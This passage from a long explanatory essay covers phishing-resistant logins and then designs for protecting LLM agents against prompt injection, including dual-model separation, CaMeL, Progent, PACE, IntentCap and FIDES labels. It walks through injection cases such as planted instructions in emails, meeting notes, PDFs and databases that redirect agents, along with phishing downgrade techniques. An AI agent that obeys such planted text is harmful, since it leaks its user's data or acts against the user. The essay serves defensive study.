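| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Tap on a phone prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |

The 100% figure for security keys rests on only about a dozen phishing attempts, as its 28-point margin of error implies. A method that let through one attempt in five would still stop twelve in a row about 7% of the time. Google chose which proof to request, generally the strongest that the account's owner could be expected to have, so the owners in different rows may have differed in other ways. The percentages also count an attempt as stopped if the attacker skipped that proof to try another.

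Text message codes blocked a surprisingly high 96% of bulk phishing attacks, presumably because most phishers in 2018 were not relaying codes while the victim was still on the fake page. Tools such as Evilginx automate the relay, so the rate is probably lower today.

None of these four sources is a controlled trial of security keys against account takeover. Google's 2018 statement and Cloudflare's report are company accounts, and Lang and colleagues and Doerfler and colleagues compared non-randomised groups. Doerfler and colleagues also ran one randomised experiment, but it measured how often legitimate users could pass a challenge and excluded security keys. The evidence is persuasive mainly because it fits how origin binding is meant to work. If it works as designed, relaying a key's signature should fail every time, even when the victim believes the phishing site is real. A single success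 would have contradicted that, and none of the four sources reports one.

### Asking for a weaker login

Origin binding protects an account only if the site requires it. In a downgrade attack, the attacker steers the victim to a weaker method that the site still accepts. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, checked 100 of the most visited websites and found 23 that accepted FIDO security keys. All 23 also let users log in another way. Most of them required users to set up a weaker method before registering a key.

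Ulqinaku and colleagues designed an attack that gets around the security key by switching to another login method. The victim types her password into a copy of Google's login page, and the attacker enters it at the real site, which requests her key. The fake page also prompts her for the key, and she touches it. The attacker can't use the result, so he discards it and selects another method on Google's site. Google requests a code from her phone app, and the fake page prompts her for one. To her, this looks like a third security step after the usual two. Google's real page described the code as an "extra step" to show that it was really her, and the researchers copied that sentence.

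The researchers tested the fake page on 51 people working through a simulated office inbox of 15 emails. Twenty-eight of them (55%) submitted their credentials and showed no sign afterwards of having noticed any phishing. Another 17 submitted credentials although they could name something suspicious, and one noticed nothing but never clicked a phishing link. Only five noticed the phishing and did not submit credentials. They relied on ordinary clues, such as an odd web address, and would have done the same without a security key. The researchers looked for participants whom the key had protected and found none, though three said that using a key had made them feel safer.

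The fake page did not log in to Google, so the study measured how many people would hand over what the attacker needs. The remaining steps are easy to automate.

Criminals have since asked users outright to avoid the stronger login method, which Okta calls FastPass. Winterford (2025), in *Threat actors*, describes a campaign seen by Okta in which someone posing as a company's chief executive told staff, "Please sign in normally, do not use the Okta FastPass feature." The attackers would have had little reason to say this unless FastPass was hindering them.

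The security company Proofpoint demonstrated an attack that does not depend on such an instruction. According to Petri's *Proofpoint Warns of New Downgrade Attack Targeting FIDO Passkey Security*, the attacker's server makes the victim's browser look like Safari on Windows, a combination that doesn't support FIDO login. The real site returns an error and offers other login methods, and the attacker captures whatever the victim enters. CyberInsider noted at the time that nobody had seen this technique in a real campaign.

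The structural defense is to refuse every weaker method. Cloudflare (2022) explained in a later post that it had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, so the attacker with three correct passwords had no code to ask for. Google's Advanced Protection works similarly. Anyone can opt in, though it is aimed at people such as journalists and politicians. Users must register at least two keys and cannot fall back on codes.

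Stronger authentication blocks some legitimate uses. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, found that Advanced Protection stopped him from reading his mail in Thunderbird, a third-party mail program he had used for encryption. Ulqinaku and colleagues explain that a service can't easily make exceptions, because if it keeps accepting a mail program or app that doesn't support FIDO, an attacker can connect through that instead.

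### Getting back in without the key

Services keep weaker methods partly because people lose their keys or leave them at home. In the data from Doerfler and colleagues, users with two-step login passed 67% of the challenges that asked for a security key, compared with 82% of those that asked for a texted code. Nearly everyone who used the key succeeded. Those who didn't use it skipped the challenge or gave up, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them.

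Account recovery has to work for someone who has no credential, and an attacker can claim to be that person. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with 500 or more employees, and 89% were confident that they could restore access for an employee who had lost a passkey. Of those, 51% attributed their confidence to an administrative recovery process, 41% to employees registering more than one credential, and 40% to a manager or colleague vouching for the person.

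A spare passkey is a structural solution because it is bound to the same site as the first. Having a manager vouch for a caller only moves the judgement of whether the request is genuine from the employee to the manager. The 89% also concerns whether real employees can get back in, and a help desk that is very good at restoring their access can let impostors in just as easily.

If an owner loses every key, a service can at least delay account recovery. Google tells Advanced Protection users that recovery may take a few days. The delay gives the owner time to notice an attacker's request, but it also keeps her locked out longer if the request is her own. Ulqinaku and colleagues doubt that careful manual recovery can work for millions of users, because it costs too much.

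### Attacks that start from a genuine login

After a login, a site gives the browser a session cookie, a secret value that the browser sends back with each request so that the site doesn't have to ask for a signature at every click. Anyone who copies the cookie can usually act as the customer until it expires. A passkey prevents attackers from stealing a cookie through a relayed login, because the login fails and the site never issues one. It doesn't stop malicious software from copying the cookie off the customer's computer.

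Lang and colleagues distinguish session duplication, where the attacker can use the account from any computer at any time, from session riding, where the attacker can act only while the victim is using their own computer. Device-bound sessions aim to limit attackers to session riding. The browser creates a key pair on the user's computer and gives the site the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to prove that it holds the private key to get a new one, so a stolen cookie soon stops working on the attacker's computer. Google has built a version called Device Bound Session Credentials into Chrome, starting with Windows, but each site also has to support it on its servers.

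Malware that stays on the computer is harder to stop, because the protocol assumes that the browser is trustworthy. In the next stage of the attack on Cloudflare, any employee who got past the page asking for a code would have started downloading AnyDesk, a remote-control program that would have let the attacker work from the employee's own machine. Nobody got that far, and Cloudflare believes its security software would have blocked the installation. A key that requires a touch hinders an intruder, but he can wait until its owner touches it for her own purposes. An employer can allow only approved programs to run on its laptops, but few people would accept that restriction on their home computers.

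Two further attacks need neither a fake site nor malware. One is device-code phishing, which abuses a login method often used by televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. The device displays a short code, and its owner enters the code on the service's real website using her phone. The attacker starts such a login on his own machine and sends the code to the victim, perhaps claiming she needs it to join a meeting. She logs in to the real site with her passkey and enters the code, and the service connects the attacker's machine to her account.

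In consent phishing, the attacker registers an app with the victim's mail provider and sends the victim to the provider's genuine page, where she can allow the app to read her mail. If she agrees, the provider gives the app its own access, so the attacker never needs her passkey.

In both cases the browser compares the right names and the signature is valid, but origin binding doesn't control what she authorises after logging in. The device-code method also lacks the Bluetooth check that stops a distant attacker when someone uses a phone's passkey to log in on a computer. Employers can switch off device-code logins for staff who don't need them and let only administrators approve new apps. Administrators can make mistakes too, but they have fewer requests to consider and more time to check them. Private customers have no administrator to review apps for them.

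### Payments the customer approves

Security keys generally have no screen. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could therefore change the details of a transaction, such as the transfer amount, and the customer would approve it by touching the key, without seeing the change.

Transaction confirmation addresses this by putting the payment's details into the signed message. In W3C's draft standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser shows the payee and amount in its own window and includes both in the data the authenticator signs. If malicious code on the shop's page changes the amount afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Chrome supports the method, but customers can't count on every bank or browser to offer it. European Union rules already require the approval code for most online payments to be specific to one amount and one payee, and banks often meet this requirement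 through their own apps.

None of this helps a customer who believes a false story. If a caller convinces her that her savings are in danger and must go to a "safe" account, the window will show the correct amount and account, and she will approve the payment because she wants to make it. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, which catches some impostors. But the bank's software has no record of why she is paying, so it can't check the caller's story. People who approve an agent's actions face a similar difficulty.

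### Why optional passkeys leave the fourth premise unmet

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion passkeys were in use. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one passkey, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. These figures may be inaccurate, since the alliance exists to promote passkeys and people don't always remember how they log in.

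Login records give lower figures. Nine large providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pooled their data for an index that the FIDO Alliance published in October 2025. On average, 93% of their accounts could have a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. A year later Dashlane (2026), which makes a password manager, found that passkeys accounted for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. In *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, Muncaster (2026) reported from the same data that passkey logins had doubled but adoption still fell short of what was needed.

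Workplaces show the same gap between having passkeys and relying on them. In the alliance's 2026 survey, 68% of organisations were deploying, piloting or using passkeys for staff, but 57% said their employees most often signed in with a method that can be phished, usually a password with a code or a phone prompt. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Yubico and Okta in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

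But even much higher figures would not show that accounts were safe from phishing, because a customer who logs in with a passkey every day counts as a regular passkey user even if her bank still accepts a password and a texted code. The useful figure would be the share of accounts that refuse every phishable method, during both login and recovery. The closest figure in the alliance's survey is the 28% of organisations that described most of their workforce as fully passwordless, but a company can drop passwords and still have a weak recovery process.

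The fourth premise, that no weaker path remains, therefore fails for most accounts. New deployments often leave a weaker path too. Jadhav (2026), in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*, describes passkeys as an alternative to passwords for the more than 23 million users of the British government's login service. According to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026), one in four major apps and services, including Netflix and Spotify, still had no passkey login of their own in June.

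Organisations that had not gone fully passwordless most often gave one of three main reasons, each named by 16%: their current methods were good enough, older systems might not work with passkeys, or they worried about recovery. Optional passkeys still do some good, because someone who hasn't typed a password in months may find it odd when a site asks for one. But this protection depends on her recognising the fake, and most people in the downgrade experiment accepted an extra step without suspicion.

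When an account has no weaker way to sign in, origin binding spares the customer from judging which site should receive her login. Software can make that judgement because a login for the bank should always go to the bank. People still have to decide whether an app should read their mail, whether a caller at the help desk has really lost his key, and whether to pay a bill, because the right answer varies from case to case.

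## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

When the office agent deleted file 13, it used a permission that its user had given it for other work. Programmers ran into the same problem in operating systems decades before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also used a file called STAT to record which language features people used. STAT was in a system directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file there, including the billing records, which were in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because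 the compiler had permission to write to BILL, and the notes replaced the billing records.

Hardy found no line of code that was wrong. The compiler could have blocked debugging notes from being written to the system directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want them there. It could have rejected the filename BILL, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

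The compiler could write to the customer's files under the customer's authority and to the system directory under Tymshare's, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy called a program in this position a confused deputy. Security engineers call the authority it misuses ambient, because the system applies it to every request the program makes, whatever its purpose.

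Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name an object and grant rights over it. Tymshare would give the compiler a token for STAT, and each customer would supply a token for the file where the debugging notes should go. A customer with no rights over BILL would have no token for it, so typing its name would achieve nothing.

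An agent that holds all its user's permissions is a confused deputy too. It acts for the user but also reads text from strangers, and its permissions apply to any tool call it makes after reading both. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied Hardy's term to the most dangerous form of prompt injection. Common login standards make this worse. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, points out that OAuth, a standard way to give an app access to someone's account, grants a whole type of operation, such as transferring money, when the task may only require sending $100 to Bob.

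In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison that Narisetty and colleagues draw.

Capabilities alone would not solve the problem for agents. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so once it had two tokens it would reliably use each for its own purpose. An agent with a token for every file on the drive could still follow an instruction in a note and use the wrong token. A designer can give the agent fewer tokens, or keep the note away from the part of the system that chooses which token to use.

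### Two models and a controller

Willison's 2023 design uses two models. The privileged model can request tool calls but reads only trusted text, mainly the user's requests. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program that sits between them, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as $VAR1. The privileged model sees these names but never the text they stand for.

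If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the parts exchange these messages:

1. The controller passes her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and call it $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the whole prompt to the quarantined model.
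6. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to display a heading followed by $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

Suppose the email contains an order to delete all her mail. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can only produce text, so the result is a strange summary. The privileged model never reads the order. The note about file 13 would fail in the same way, because the privileged model would receive only the user's request to move a meeting, which doesn't involve deleting a file.

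*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this pattern in a formal model of agents and verifies its theorems with proof-checking software. In the formal model, the privileged side runs a fixed plan, so an injection can't add a tool call and can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong. This limit comes from how the parts connect, so it holds even if the quarantined model follows every injection it reads.

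Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model sorts an email into fixed categories, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those words and pass it on. A single word from a fixed list can't carry an attacker's instruction, but it can still be the wrong word. If the privileged model pays anything classified as an invoice, an attacker could profit by getting a complaint misclassified as one.

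Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The design also trusts everything the user types, including text she has copied from a hostile web page. The summary on her screen can also be an attack. Willison imagines one that contains her encoded private data and tells her to paste it into a website to receive a funny picture of a monkey. Because the quarantined model has no tools, the attacker uses phishing to get the user to send the data herself.

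### Sending Bob the document

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described a more serious gap in the pattern. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and says the flaw was new to him. A user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

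The privileged model can plan this task without seeing the notes: the controller finds them, has the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. But if an attacker has added a line to the notes that gives his own address as Bob's, the quarantined model may return that address. The controller then stores it in a variable, and the privileged model instructs the controller to send the document to the address in that variable. The attacker receives the document even though the planned steps ran in the right order and none were added.

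An attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's name. Bob would then receive a file that the user never meant to send him, which might benefit Bob or an attacker who can read his mail.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow security from data-flow security. Control flow is which tool calls the agent runs, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values into those calls and conditions. Separating the models protects control flow, because only the privileged model writes the plan. It does not protect data flow, because the values still come from text that an attacker may have written.

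A plan with branches gives an attacker some influence over what happens next. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document unless the notes say he no longer needs it, the contents of the notes determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can affect the choice among branches already in the plan but cannot add a new one.

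How much protection this limit gives depends on the plan's branches. Foerster and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write branches in advance for whatever might appear, such as a pop-up asking about cookies. The researchers drew fake cookie pop-ups inside advertisements that could send the agent to a site controlled by the attacker. They call this branch steering. Screen-based tasks give the attacker many more branches to target, because their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for tasks where the agent used well-defined tools such as "send email".

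Malicious data can also leak secrets through a step that the user wanted. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent plans to answer a stranger's email by giving the quarantined model both the email and the user's private notes. The email contains an instruction to quote the notes in the reply. The quarantined model follows it, and the planned sending step delivers the notes to the stranger. An honest reply depends only on the email, so the planner could have prevented the leak by leaving the notes out, but it had to decide what to include before anyone had read the email.

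### How CaMeL checks the values

CaMeL, the system that Google DeepMind proposed along with the Bob example, keeps the two models and adds checks on the data. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
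title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records what each value derives from. Here, the address and the title both derive from the notes, and the choice of document derives from the title. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL tags a value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (the people who may see it).

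Before each tool runs, the interpreter calls a policy check, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The function returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's account, a rule for sending mail can allow messages to known, trusted addresses immediately and require the user's approval for any other address. Another rule might block sending a private document to anyone outside its list of readers. Either rule would catch the attacker's address in the notes.

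Neither rule determines whether an address is Bob's. If Bob is a new client whose address appears only in the notes, the software has the same reason to stop the genuine address as the false one. A bank doesn't have this problem with a passkey, because it can check the login against a key the customer registered beforehand. A contact list does a similar job for an agent, but only for people already on it. The swapped document is harder to catch, because if the notes name a file that Bob may read but the user didn't mean to send, a rule about recipients and readers will let it through.

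Tags can also block harmless work. Dongol added CaMeL-style tags to the agent that answers a stranger's email and proved that the private notes could not leak through its replies, whatever the quarantined model did. But the quarantined model has the notes in its input when it writes a reply, so the interpreter marks every reply as private and the check blocks harmless replies too.

CaMeL's name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but it uses the term differently from Hardy. A classical capability is held by a program and is both necessary and sufficient for an action. CaMeL's capabilities are tags attached to data. They grant no permission themselves, but are checked against a separate rule before a tool call may proceed. This is closer to information-flow control, the practice of labelling data by trust and secrecy and checking the labels before an action. In Hardy's system,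 a customer without a token for BILL could not even ask the compiler to write there, whereas a program in CaMeL can attempt to send mail to any address. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on somebody having written a rule that refuses the wrong addresses.

Because the whole plan is a program, it can also be checked before any of it runs. CaMeL applies its rules to each tool call only when that call is due to run, so a long task may use a lot of computing before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL that checks the program in advance. Suppose a security team requires approval from its incident-response staff before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT searches the possible paths through the program for one that disconnects a computer without that approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the privileged model, which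 can then repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that span a whole task, such as that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. CaMeL has no natural way to express such rules. The search simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### Where the separation can fail

The limit on control flow depends on the privileged model reading only trusted text. This is easy to arrange for one agent with one user but harder when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the task, one queried a database, and one sent notifications. The researchers asked the coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

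The first two agents ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the coordinator pasted the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as a request from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the planted text and wrote a program that sent the message to Julie and then emailed it to the outsider. Each agent kept the separation internally, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

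The researchers had set no rules on arguments because they wanted to test the separation alone. Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values derived from untrusted data. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions and handles the values only by name, as it would in Willison's design.

The checks on data flow also depend on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL has no proof of this and identifies programs that could leak a secret. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he is nervous about ordinary users doing this.

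### Granting the agent less authority

A designer can also limit what the agent can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of language model. They suggest building agents for narrower jobs and describe six ways to do so, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

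| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the request itself can lead to the wrong action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the body of a planned email, but not a recipient already set in the plan |
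| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and returns, for instance, yes or no | Get its own file counted as an invoice |
| Dual model | Willison's design, with names standing in for text | Change the values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the model's memory once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query |

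Some of these patterns fall short of the principle. In the second pattern's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can completely rewrite the schedule. A false schedule might only confuse the boss, but rewriting a payment instruction or medical referral in the same way could do real harm. The map-reduce pattern is stricter. In its example, an injection in a file can only get that file included among the invoices, which the attacker could also have done by submitting a fake invoice.

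A system can also apply the principle literally, by taking tools away from the agent. When the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. Dongol calls this a fence, and he proved that an injection then reveals nothing to the attacker beyond what the agent's normal work could already reveal. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the plan runs on trusted software. If the plan revokes the sending tool even one step after the model reads a hostile email, the model may already have used it. The fence also blocks legitimate work, since an agent that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't reply to that email.

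*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts individual tool calls instead. Progent is a software layer between an agent and its tools, and it needs no second model to do the reading. Each of its rules allows or forbids a certain tool with certain arguments. For example, a rule could allow Slack messages with any text to one named person. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

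Few people would write such a list for every task, so a language model writes the first version from the user's request, before it has seen anything untrusted. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one.

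Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read mail, look up the account and post. These are added permissions, so they need approval. Once the agent has found the account's name, the model proposes restricting posts to that account, and this takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects the addition, and the approver can refuse it.

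*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a review of agent defenses, warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver prevents this unless the change is approved, but an operator can set Progent to approve every new permission automatically. In that case, the only safeguard against a new permission is the model's ability to resist the injection.

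Unlike the two-model designs, Progent doesn't protect control flow. The agent still reads the hostile email, and the email can influence any call that the policy allows. In the Slack example, it could change what the agent posts, though not where. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product, and attacks on what the agent tells its user. Progent's advantage is that developers can add it to an existing agent without a redesign.

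Limiting the number of calls can fail to stop an attack. Dongol describes an agent that may send one message per task and should use it to answer a meeting request with the user's calendar. The request also asks for a private reset code. If the model follows that instruction before sending the planned reply, it uses up its one message, so the attacker gets the code and the software blocks the real reply.

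### Tying each permission to its source

Two proposals from 2026 grant permissions according to the task and also track which source supplied each part of a tool call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's permissions from the user's authenticated request alone. Each permission covers a particular purpose, resource and set of arguments, and has a budget and an expiry date. No text from the model or a web page can create or widen a permission. These permissions are much closer to Hardy's capabilities than CaMeL's tags are, because each grants the right to do a specific thing.

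PACE makes two checks immediately before a tool runs. The first is whether the user's request authorises every effect the call would have. The second uses a record of where each argument came from to detect any path from a secret or from untrusted text to an unsafe effect. PACE has to break any such path, usually by blocking the call. The two checks catch different problems. For instance, a request to email Bob may authorise the email without settling whether it should contain a password.

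Li and colleagues proved their guarantees for a strict version in which a call must pass both checks, but they tested a looser one, in which a call that fails the check on sources can still run if the user's request authorises its effects. They loosened it because the check on sources, used alone, prevented most useful work on several of their tests. The proof about sources therefore doesn't cover everything the tested version does. PACE also recognises secrets by comparing text, so it can find a password that is copied or encoded in a standard way, but may miss one that the model has paraphrased or split up. It can't check effects that a tool's description leaves out.

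In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) consider the individual parts of a permission. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files, save them as spreadsheets and report the result as an issue in a named repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to create the issue in the attacker's repository instead. A list of allowed tools would not prevent this, because the agent needs the tool that creates issues to do what the user asked. A list of banned websites would not prevent it either, because both repositories are on GitHub.

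Their system, IntentCap, assigns each part of the permission to one of four sources:

- The user supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a company procedure, supply the steps.
- The tool's own description supplies the form of the call.
- Results from files and tools supply only observed values, such as the contents of the tables.

In IntentCap, a language model proposes a short-lived, single-use permission, here for one issue in one repository. Ordinary software then checks that every part of the permission came from the right source. The PDF may influence the text of the issue, but the repository's name has to match something the user specified. If the model proposes the attacker's repository, the software finds no match and refuses. IntentCap also refuses to take a destination from a document the user pasted into her request,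 which partly addresses Willison's worry about copied text.

Of these designs, this one most resembles the browser's comparison of names at login. The software doesn't evaluate whether the PDF's instruction sounds reasonable, just as the browser doesn't evaluate how convincing a page looks. But the evidence for it is preliminary. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from existing tests through the checker. They left for future work any tests with attacks on a complete working agent or with attackers who adapt to the system.

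IntentCap can enforce its rule in the GitHub example because the user named the repository. In the Bob example, the user named only Bob and said his address was in the notes. A rule that takes destinations only from the user would block both the attacker's address and Bob's real one. If she lets the agent take the address from the notes, anyone who can edit the notes can choose where the document goes.

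## Labels that limit what untrusted data may influence

CaMeL, PACE and IntentCap all record where data came from and check that record before a tool runs. But agents constantly mix data from different sources, as when they summarize five emails, so the software needs a rule for how far to trust the result. Information-flow control has had such a rule since the 1970s.

### Combining labels

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced a piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may learn it. In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted and either public or private, which gives four possible labels:

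```
              (untrusted, private)
              /                  \
(untrusted, public)        (trusted, private)
              \                  /
               (trusted, public)
```

Labels higher in the diagram carry more restrictions, and data may move up but not down. Software can safely treat a trusted public note as untrusted or private, though this is less convenient. If it treats an untrusted note as trusted, it may let an injection through. Neither of the two middle labels ranks above the other because they restrict different things. One covers public data that may be false, such as a web page, and the other covers reliable data that is secret, such as a payroll file.

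When an agent combines data, the result gets the join of the labels, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as each of them. The symbol for a join is ⊔. If an agent writes a paragraph using a payroll file and a web page, the paragraph's label is

```
(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)
```

The paragraph might contain salaries, so the agent must not publish it. It might also repeat instructions from the web page, so the agent must not let it trigger a payment.

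A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above them both, called their join, and a highest label below them both. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) used lattices to track secrets through a program. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) applied similar ideas to trust. One of Biba's policies lowers a program's integrity level whenever the program reads less trustworthy data, and labelled agents do much the same.

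Confidentiality labels can also list the permitted readers, as CaMeL's tags do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about the company's prototypes, gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only people who could read both emails may read a reply based on both:

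```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it. Nobody in this example is an attacker, so the labels can also stop careless mistakes.

An integrity label can similarly list the possible writers of a piece of data. When software combines data from two sources, it takes the union of their lists, because anyone who could have changed either source could have influenced the result.

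Both rules are as restrictive as the CaMeL-style tags that blocked harmless replies in Dongol's example. Once the agent has read the two emails, even a reply to Marco about lunch gets the label {Alex}.

### How FIDES applies the labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that uses these labels. FIDES keeps a context label, the join of the labels of everything the main model has read so far. The user's request starts the conversation and is normally labeled trusted and public.

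1. The model reads the conversation and either answers the user or requests a tool call. The request gets the context label, because anything in the conversation may have influenced it.
2. If the request contains variable names, FIDES replaces them with the stored values, which keep their own labels.
3. A policy check compares these labels with the rules for that tool and blocks the call if it breaks one.
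4. Otherwise the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and any data that the tool read.
5. FIDES looks at each field of the result. The model sees a field only if adding it would leave the context label unchanged. FIDES stores every other field and shows the model a variable name instead.

In an email, for example, the model might see the date that the mail system recorded, with variable names in place of the subject and body. Willison's design hides every tool result from the planning model, whereas FIDES hides only the restricted parts, so FIDES's model can plan one step at a time from the trusted results it has seen.

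When the model needs to work with hidden text, it can send a question and the variable that holds the text to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable with the appropriate label. It can also inspect the variable directly, which puts the text into the conversation and raises the context label.

Suppose a user asks for her three latest emails to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. If the main model has the quarantined model write the summary and passes that summary on as a variable, its request to send the message stays trusted, but if it reads the emails first, the request becomes untrusted.

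FIDES has two main rules for the policy check. The rule on consequential actions, such as payments, requires both the call and all its arguments to be trusted:

```
label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(argument n) = (trusted, any)
```

The rule on permitted readers covers tools that send information somewhere. Everyone who can read the destination must be allowed to read the data:

```
readers(destination) ⊆ readers(data)
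```

Applied strictly, the rule on consequential actions would block the Slack summary because the message text is untrusted. An operator can relax the rule for individual arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in the message while still requiring a trusted recipient. The relaxed rule would still reject the address given for Bob in the meeting notes, whether it was his real address or the attacker's.

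If an operator enforces only the rule on permitted readers, injected text can still make the agent act, but it can't make the agent show data to anyone outside the list. If the operator enforces only the rule on consequential actions, the agent can still send secrets out, but only when no untrusted text influenced the decision to send them. In that case the user presumably meant to send them, although Costa and colleagues point out that models also misread honest requests.

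Microsoft's sample rule for its Teams chat service combines the two ideas. The agent may send a message if its context is trusted, or if everyone in the channel may already read the contents. Otherwise, the software asks the user whether to send it and names the people who would learn something new.

### A malicious bug report

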